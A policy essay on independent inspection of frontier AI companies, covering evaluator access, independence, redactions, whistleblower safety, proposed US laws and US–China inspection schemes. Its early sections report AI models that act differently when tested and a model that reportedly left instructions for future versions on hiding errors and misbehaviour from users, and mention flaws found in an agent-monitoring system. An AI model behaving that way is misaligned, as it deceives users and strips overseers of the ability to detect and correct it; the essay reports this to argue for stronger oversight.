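The public learns about wrongdoing at an AI company only if inspectors can reach the evidence, recognise what it means and publish what they found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their chances of completing each step are 90%, 80% and 25%. The chance that the public finds out is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 18%. Giving inspectors complete access would raise it only to 20%, but raising the chance of publication to 75% would raise it to 54%. A company can therefore offer impressive access at little risk if it controls what inspectors publish. In the signalling model, this combined probability determines whether a dishonest company would risk copying an honest one's offer.

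### Access to training records as well as the finished model

How much inspectors need to see depends on the claim they are checking. To find out how well a model answers questions about dangerous viruses, an evaluator mainly needs access to the model and enough time. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

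Checking whether a model works against its developer is harder, because models may behave differently when they detect a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Records of what the model did during training and in everyday use inside the company might help, but more tests of the finished model won't solve the problem.

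According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions on how to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. An evaluator who arrived after training could easily miss this. Apollo Research's case for embedding evaluators rests on evidence of this kind. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* reports that Apollo wanted employee-level access, including access to training data and evaluation records.

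METR went further in its October proposal, asking that independent researchers ideally get the training code and the company's simulation tools, as Mother Jones notes. An evaluator could then change part of the training and see whether the misbehaviour disappears, instead of relying on the company's explanation of the cause.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), ties the access auditors need to how sure they must be. At the lowest of its four assurance levels, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, they verify claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. To reach the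 highest level, evaluators working inside a company also need a way to check that the records they see are complete.

### What METR could check before it had an office at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work several times before October 2026, with narrower access. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models causing a catastrophe through sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by one of its teams and sample data from its alignment tests. It also let METR interview key employees. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

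The review led Anthropic to improve its report. A draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's objections. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests.

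In May 2026 METR was more critical of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

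Limited access was therefore enough to find weak arguments and a counting mistake in what Anthropic supplied. It was less useful for finding what Anthropic had left out, because METR's questions started from Anthropic's own account. Direct testing found problems that Anthropic could not have put in a risk report, since it presumably didn't know about them. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

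### Who chooses the inspector, and who pays?

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Standard reports that the signatories set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

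Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition because it also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. If Accenture's evaluators published a damaging report, those businesses might hesitate to buy. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, but that alone does not break the third condition if the fee is the same whatever Accenture finds.

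But even an inspector on a fixed fee can feel pressure if the client can hire somebody else next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how strong this pressure can be. Heavily polluting plants there had to commission environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

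For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants to check the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

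Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and became more truthful only at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained by the new rules attracting more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

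The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. It also concerned something easy to measure, since a second engineer can test the same chimney, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is being deceptive. Gujarat's auditors were largely interchangeable, but AI evaluators may not be. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Choosing among them at random might assign biology specialists to examine a training run.

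AI developers could still copy the central pool. Each would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose a qualified evaluator. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. American bank supervision already works partly like this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees those banks pay, but a bank that dislikes its examiners' findings can't cut the fee or pick new examiners.

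The company could keep some say over who inspects it. Under IAEA safeguards, a state may object to a particular inspector, but the agency proposes the names and can take repeated refusals to its board. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNA reports that experts consider this a threat to the evaluators' independence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

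METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and Anthropic said in September that METR would use its own funding for embedded work.

David Sacks has questioned METR's independence, partly because of personal ties. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address the ties, and METR's own disclosures give that complaint some support. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations were close to employees of AI companies. METR has since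 adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, thinks such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey is better evidence of its independence than its funding rules, because METR published it while relying on Anthropic for access.

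### Why evidence about risk is often a trade secret

The facts that show whether a model is dangerous often also show how to build it. An example from METR's 2025 review is *effective compute*, an estimate of how much computing power a model's performance would have required with a fixed set of algorithms. A large jump in effective compute between two models is a warning that the newer one may be much more capable. Competitors can also use it to judge how quickly the company is progressing.

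Anthropic removed this estimate from its public report, along with details of how it filters training data and trains its models, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions justified but recommended that Anthropic summarise the evidence about differences between its models, and Anthropic then added some details. Readers still couldn't see the estimate, but they knew that METR had seen it and thought it supported the conclusion.

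Evaluators' right to contest redactions publicly is useful even though readers never see the hidden text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies redact a passage in each of 100 reports, and that 20 of those passages would change a reader's mind. If evaluators can't comment, a reader must treat each redaction as 20% likely to matter. If evaluators object to 15 of those 20 redactions and mistakenly object to 4 of the 80 harmless ones, a contested redaction is 79% likely to matter and an uncontested one only 6%. Companies also have less to gain from hiding bad news, because an objection may draw attention to it.

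This works only if evaluators are willing to object to redactions. An evaluator that fears losing access may let a doubtful redaction pass, and readers would wrongly take its silence as approval. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the evaluator to comment on every redaction, as METR did in 2025, so that objecting becomes a normal part of the review.

METR's October proposals also included timely publication and openness about limits on access. A company can reasonably ask for time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it, but without a deadline it could delay a report until people have lost interest in the model. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, handles this problem by normally giving the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishing the details, fixed or not. METR and Redwood published their summary of OpenAI's monitoring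 72 days after their visit ended, so a 90-day limit seems workable for at least some AI evaluations.

### Can employees talk to inspectors safely?

Even an evaluator with wide access may need employees to explain which records matter. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised doubts about whether its staff can safely give such explanations. On 1 October 2026 the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the case included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

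One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account, in which OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said wrong or when. He believed the real reason was that he had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

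Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Jasmine Wang warned that other employees would conclude from the dismissals that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. In a joint letter, the three dismissed researchers also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

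OpenAI answered the letter on 9 October. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Its research leaders wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. They did not describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

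Outsiders can't settle this dispute, since OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI denied dismissing the three for raising safety concerns but did not deny that the case involved their contact with an evaluator. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who gives an outsider secrets without permission, even if the outsider was invited. However, the remaining employees don't know what the three did wrong, so cautious ones will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

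Written rules would reassure staff more than a general promise. If a company listed what staff may tell an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, they would not have to guess what is allowed. The private interviews that METR proposed would also help, because managers would not find out who had said what.

Employees who speak to inspectors have only patchy legal protection. American law forbids banks from punishing employees who report possible violations to a federal banking regulator. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. The California law does not mention private evaluators, so an AI company that wants its staff to speak to them freely has to write that protection into its own contracts.

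### Six evaluators and sixty-five bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, arguing in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of established procedure. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time just keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings.

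In 2012 Thomas Curry, then US Comptroller of the Currency, told the Senate that his agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. The bank had roughly 260,000 employees, or about 4,000 per examiner. That ratio is a poor guide to how many evaluators Anthropic needs, because AI agents produce so many of the records that evaluators have to examine. Judged by staff size alone, six evaluators would be plenty, since Anthropic has far fewer employees than the bank.

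Leaving the reading to AI agents is not yet a good solution. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose team did this when investigating the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR's team at Anthropic can't easily pass extra work to colleagues either, because it must keep what it learns separate from the rest of METR.

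Adding inspectors is not enough if they look in the wrong place. Curry was testifying because JPMorgan had just lost money on derivatives traded by a unit in London, and the losses eventually exceeded $6 billion. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that the bank had stopped sending the OCC some of the unit's regular reports early in 2012, and that the examiners did not notice. A small team of inspectors at an AI company could make the same mistake, but it can reduce the risk by choosing a few important questions and publishing a list of what it did not examine. Krell suggests that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable.

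### What stops a company from ending the arrangement?

If ten companies admit evaluators, and three of them quietly withdraw before damaging reports on them are published, the public will see seven favourable reports and no bad ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, under rules that let participants drop out silently. Those rules may have been a sensible concession to get four competitors into a pilot, but they mean readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left.

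A company has less reason to end an inspection arrangement if doing so would look as bad as the report it fears. Some inexpensive contract terms can help create that deterrent. If evaluators publish on fixed dates, outsiders will notice a missing report. A three-month notice period would give evaluators time to finish work under way, and a right to publish a closing statement would let them say whether the company ended the arrangement because of something they found. The signalling literature suggests putting money in escrow, which would be a stronger deterrent, though no AI company is known to have offered it.

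A company that admits inspectors for a fixed term can avoid further scrutiny without breaking the contract. When Apollo's four months at OpenAI are over, OpenAI can decline to renew the agreement. If such agreements renewed automatically unless the company publicly canceled them, the company would have to explain its decision to stop.

### A test for any pledge

A reader can ask seven questions about an offer to admit inspectors.

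| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| **What can the inspectors see?** | Only finished models, or only records that the company selects |
| **Who chose them?** | The company did, and it can reject team members without giving a reason |
| **Who pays them, and what else do they sell?** | The company can cut their income, or is also their business partner |
| **Who decides what they publish, and when?** | The company can delay a report indefinitely or make redactions that nobody may discuss |
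| **Can employees speak to them safely?** | Managers find out who spoke, or the rules are not in writing |
| **Are there enough of them?** | They cannot say how much of the relevant material they examined |
| **What happens if the company sends them away?** | Nobody outside would notice |

If a company hasn't published an answer, readers can reasonably assume the answer is poor, since a good one would be easy to publish. The White House Accord's promise of "an independent external auditor or evaluator" doesn't address any of the seven questions. METR's arrangement at Anthropic does well on access and publication, but Anthropic chose the evaluator and has announced no penalty for ending the access.

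Once an arrangement has run for about a year, a quicker test is to look for a published finding that the company would rather have kept quiet. METR's review of the February risk report contains one. Apollo's first two reports on OpenAI will show whether that pilot's terms allow such findings to be published.

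## Do voluntary inspections lead to binding law or an international agreement?

Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators under arrangements that they could end or decline to renew. A law could require them to admit inspectors, along with competitors that have made no such commitment. An agreement with China could cover developers that no American law does. Voluntary inspections might help bring about such a law or agreement by showing that outsiders can check an AI company without ruining it, or they might persuade politicians that nothing more is necessary. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed compulsory audits, but Congress had not enacted them. The American and Chinese governments were discussing AI but had not agreed on any inspections.

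### Does voluntary inspection prepare the way for a law or head it off?

Legislators may find it easier to require something that companies already do, because they can see what it costs and copy terms that have worked. Companies that already accept evaluators have a reason to support a law that makes their competitors do the same. Financial audits in the United States developed roughly this way, becoming common before Congress required them.

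Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett predict the opposite in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want a new rule have to spend money and effort campaigning for it. Companies can prevent the campaign by improving their conduct just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict inspection is worth 10 to the public, and that a campaign for a law costs 2 and has a 50% chance of success. If companies offer nothing, campaigning is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2, or 3, so the public campaigns. If companies already provide inspection worth *v*, a law adds only 10 − *v*, and a campaign is worthwhile only if

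0.5(10 − *v*) > 2

This requires *v* to be below 6, so companies can prevent the campaign by offering inspection worth 6. They will do so if it costs them less than the risk of a strict law. Heading off a law can therefore benefit both sides, since the public gets 6 without a campaign instead of an expected 3 with one. Maxwell and colleagues also found support for the model in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where conservation groups had more members, which made regulation a bigger threat.

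The public benefits only if it can tell what the voluntary inspection is worth. If inspection that looks worth 6 is really worth 2, the public drops its campaign and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have had by continuing. The same happens if companies weaken the inspection terms once there is less pressure for a law.

The model also implies that companies will offer little when a law is unlikely. If a probable veto cuts the campaign's chance of success to 20%, the campaign just breaks even when companies offer nothing. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, yet Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators, so fear of an imminent federal law can't fully explain their decision. State laws, lawsuits and the companies' alarm after the summer's incidents probably mattered too.

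### What legislators have proposed

The table lists the main measures on outside inspection.

| Measure | Outside inspection | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI** | Outside evaluation of the most capable models, with two exceptions | Published July 2025; the legal duties behind it began that August |
| **California's SB 53** | Developers disclose what part outside evaluators played, but need not use any | In force since January 2026 |
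| **California's SB 813** | State-approved private bodies certify developers that apply | Introduced in 2025 |
| **California's AB 1405** | AI auditors enrol with the state | Introduced in 2025, with enrolment planned from January 2027 |
| **Great American AI Act** | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Released June 2026 |
| **FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)** | Independent audits by licensed organisations | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
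| **Amodei's outline** | Audits, embedded evaluators and government power to block unsafe models | Essay of 30 November 2026 |

The European code comes closest to a general duty to admit outside evaluators. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work. Voluntary programmes that train more evaluators would make that exception harder to use.

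The two California bills take indirect approaches. Under SB 813 as first proposed, certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits, so the state would reward inspection without requiring it. AB 1405 would let the state hold auditors accountable for misconduct.

Anthropic used to support laws that mainly required companies to disclose information. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the measures Anthropic backed. In June 2026 Amodei said disclosure was no longer enough. Anthropic proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. A government agency could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks. The rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup>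 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

The same month, Congress received its first large audit proposal, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page bipartisan bill paired audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

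Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone measure drawn from that larger bill. Its sponsors include Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties would vary with their size and that national standards would replace differing state rules.

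Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, explains that the government would license competing organisations to carry out the audits and judge whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risks. These organisations could improve their methods over time, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose judgements turned out badly. Fathom praises this approach, which it developed, but also wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Licensing alone does not remove the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed. If developers can choose which licensed organisation audits them, the organisations may compete to be lenient, and the government might not discover this until something has gone wrong.

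In September, OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), so both leading companies say they want some compulsory inspection. This fits the hopeful view, but Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators can't have produced the two federal bills, because both came before it. Earlier voluntary testing may have made audits look practical to the bills' sponsors.

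### Amodei's outline of 30 November

The pledge's influence is clearer in Amodei's own outline for legislation, which would make embedded evaluators one of five legal requirements. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, summarises the others. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a more advanced successor. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

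Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for everyone. The difference isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company that waits alone loses much more ground to its competitors than it would if they all had to wait. If that is Anthropic's reasoning, its voluntary steps show the least it would accept under a law, and legislators who copied them would ask for too little.

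Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions conflict with the usual bargain, in which companies accept a federal rule to escape stricter state ones. He also writes that nobody should rely entirely on self-regulation by large technology companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his earlier view that companies should set standards voluntarily alongside legislation.

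Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason to doubt the outline. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, which did none of the things Amodei describes. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden certain state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Anthropic's June proposal had asked for a much broader blocking power. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. That would be more informative than another essay, because Anthropic would have to either openly oppose its own principles or help pass rules that bind it.

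Compulsory inspection could also lose much of its value in practice. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A company can similarly prepare one account of its practices for auditors and use another to make decisions. Embedded evaluators might notice the difference, which is a good reason for a law to include them.

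### Would inspection be enough without a ban?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want stricter limits on AI than the slowdown Amodei wants. The bill they introduced in September would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" instead of just easing off. They object to letting development continue, but have not argued against inspection itself. A ban would also need inspectors, since a company could otherwise break it in secret.

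Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more specific objection to inspection. They argue that judging models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Dangerous work might then continue "with a stamp of approval". This is the harmful case in Maxwell's model, where people stop campaigning because the inspection looks better than it is. The argument is strong against permitting a model's release on the basis of an audit, but weaker against inspections that only check whether a company follows its stated procedures, because evaluators can do that without predicting what a model will do.

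### The White House and the veto

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary action, as in the White House Accord. Before his September summit with President Xi Jinping of China, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

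November's midterm elections made Congress more likely to act, but Trump can still veto a bill. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it normally needs. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so even if all Democrats voted to override, they would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act lapses if the outgoing Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

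Wiblin suggests some ways around the veto. Congress could attach measures to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to reject, and whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting might win very large majorities. Committees could also question company staff under oath, for example about safety tests whose results were too embarrassing to publish. Such hearings would give the public some of what inspections are meant to provide, without a new law. He expects stronger rules to require another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. Wiblin is a commentator who wants regulation, but the vote counts support his forecast.

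### A proposal to exchange inspectors with China

American law doesn't apply to Chinese laboratories, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which the United States and China would each send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The United States would slow its own development and offer China a reciprocal audit.

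Inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, a company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question employees and use AI agents to search the records for suspicious activity. This access would let them check compliance with fairly detailed limits, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. They would look for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each side had declared, and by checking satellite images and electricity use.

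The proposal assumes that both countries want to prevent an AI disaster wherever it starts, because rogue agents or AI-assisted terrorism could harm both. It also assumes that inspection would reveal little that spies can't already get. Employees change jobs and publish research, and companies struggle to keep out state hackers. A country that refused inspection would have trouble hiding its secret projects and protecting them from theft or sabotage.

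The argument about spying is overstated, because a spy gets fragments and has to work out which ones matter, while an inspector with access to the code and the people who wrote it could learn how everything fits together. The commentary compares the plan with American and Russian inspectors counting each other's nuclear warheads. Hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how to build one, but a work log at an AI company may contain the method itself.

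The commentary suggests that a country denied access could disrupt its rival's training runs or chip suppliers. A government that took this threat of sabotage seriously would also have a reason to keep inspectors out, because they would learn where its training runs take place and how they work.

### The leader has more to lose

Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability. An AI race may have no such balance, because a country that gets far enough ahead might stay ahead. The country behind would welcome inspections that could reveal a breakthrough by the leader, but the leader would have little reason to allow them.

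In an example with invented numbers, each month of lead is worth 1 to the leading country, inspection would let the follower close half the gap, and a safer race is worth 5 to each country. A country eight months ahead would lose 4 and gain 5, so it would accept inspection, but a country 12 months ahead would lose 6 for the same gain and refuse. The follower gains from both the safer race and the smaller gap, so the leader can't use the follower's enthusiasm to judge whether the offer is fair.

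American officials currently argue like the leader in this example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

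Dual use makes inspection harder still, because the same group of AI chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking whether a training run had stayed within an agreed limit might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computers for a war, or which buildings do military work. The same conflict between transparency and security kept inspectors out of interwar aircraft factories.

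Daley considers a narrower bargain. Each country would announce in advance any training run above a certain size, and a jointly run office would compare specified records with the number of chips. The office would ask for further access only if the records suggested cheating. Both countries could keep developing AI without either being taken by surprise. They would still have to make a political decision about how much doubt to tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. The right number could not be determined technically, and the two sides never agreed on one.

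Daley thinks better technology could make this problem worse. If AI helps inspectors infer more from the same records, the host will hand over fewer records. Critics at home can then say that cheating would go unnoticed and can demand more access, which makes the host worry more about spying.

### Who would do the inspecting?

The two countries in a bilateral arms control agreement have nearly always inspected each other. An Uppsala University study by Chennery and colleagues found that in agreements with more than two parties, the parties inspected each other in only 53% of the mechanisms. A body set up by the treaty did the inspecting in 26%, and an existing outside body did it in 21%. These two kinds of body also carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, in which one party asks for a check because it suspects another of cheating.

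The study was done in a short research sprint, and the figures show what governments agreed to, which may not be what worked best. But they suggest that the United States and China would each want their own people on the inspection teams. An international body might be more useful when one accuses the other, since its findings would be harder to dismiss as hostile propaganda. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start with two-country agreements to oversee laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate.

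Stricter limits would need many more inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anthropic's proposed audit law would start to apply at ten times the treaty's threshold for a ban. Under the treaty, inspectors would have continuing physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

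Researchers can make AI more capable by improving its algorithms, so counting chips would not be enough. The draft would therefore also restrict research, using interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to make enforcement feasible. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

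### Can computers replace some of the inspectors?

Harack argues that software can check a claim while revealing less than a human inspector would, because a person can't be made to forget what they saw. Under *confidential computing*, the developer and the evaluator first examine the code for a test. Special hardware then runs the test on the developer's private data and releases only the result. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version in which both sides had data to protect. An evaluator may need to keep its questions secret because questions about biological weapons can contain dangerous knowledge, and because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

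Harack considers this good enough for commercial models. It is more useful for American audits than for an agreement with China, because today's hardware was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

A stronger system would have the developer's computers record a digital fingerprint of each calculation and the data it used. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if the developer later changed the data. Inspectors could then run their checks in a secure data centre that both countries oversaw. Harack expects a complete system to take a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking. AI Frontiers replies that human inspectors could start at once. Governments that want to start sooner would therefore have to let inspectors see more confidential information.

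### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described it in almost the same words, but Washington called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by or in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither mentioned inspection in its statement.

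On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually help inspectors, who would need tests that both governments accept. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

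Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". This was a clear change of tone, as Trump had argued that regulation would help China win. However, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

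Bessent described one substantive point of agreement between the presidents, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be extremely hard to inspect. A commander who approves an AI system's plan in two seconds is involved in some sense, and software that needs human approval today may not need it after an update.

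By early December the dialogue had produced an agreement in principle that the two countries would warn each other, a statement about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may already have been close to the most the relationship could support.

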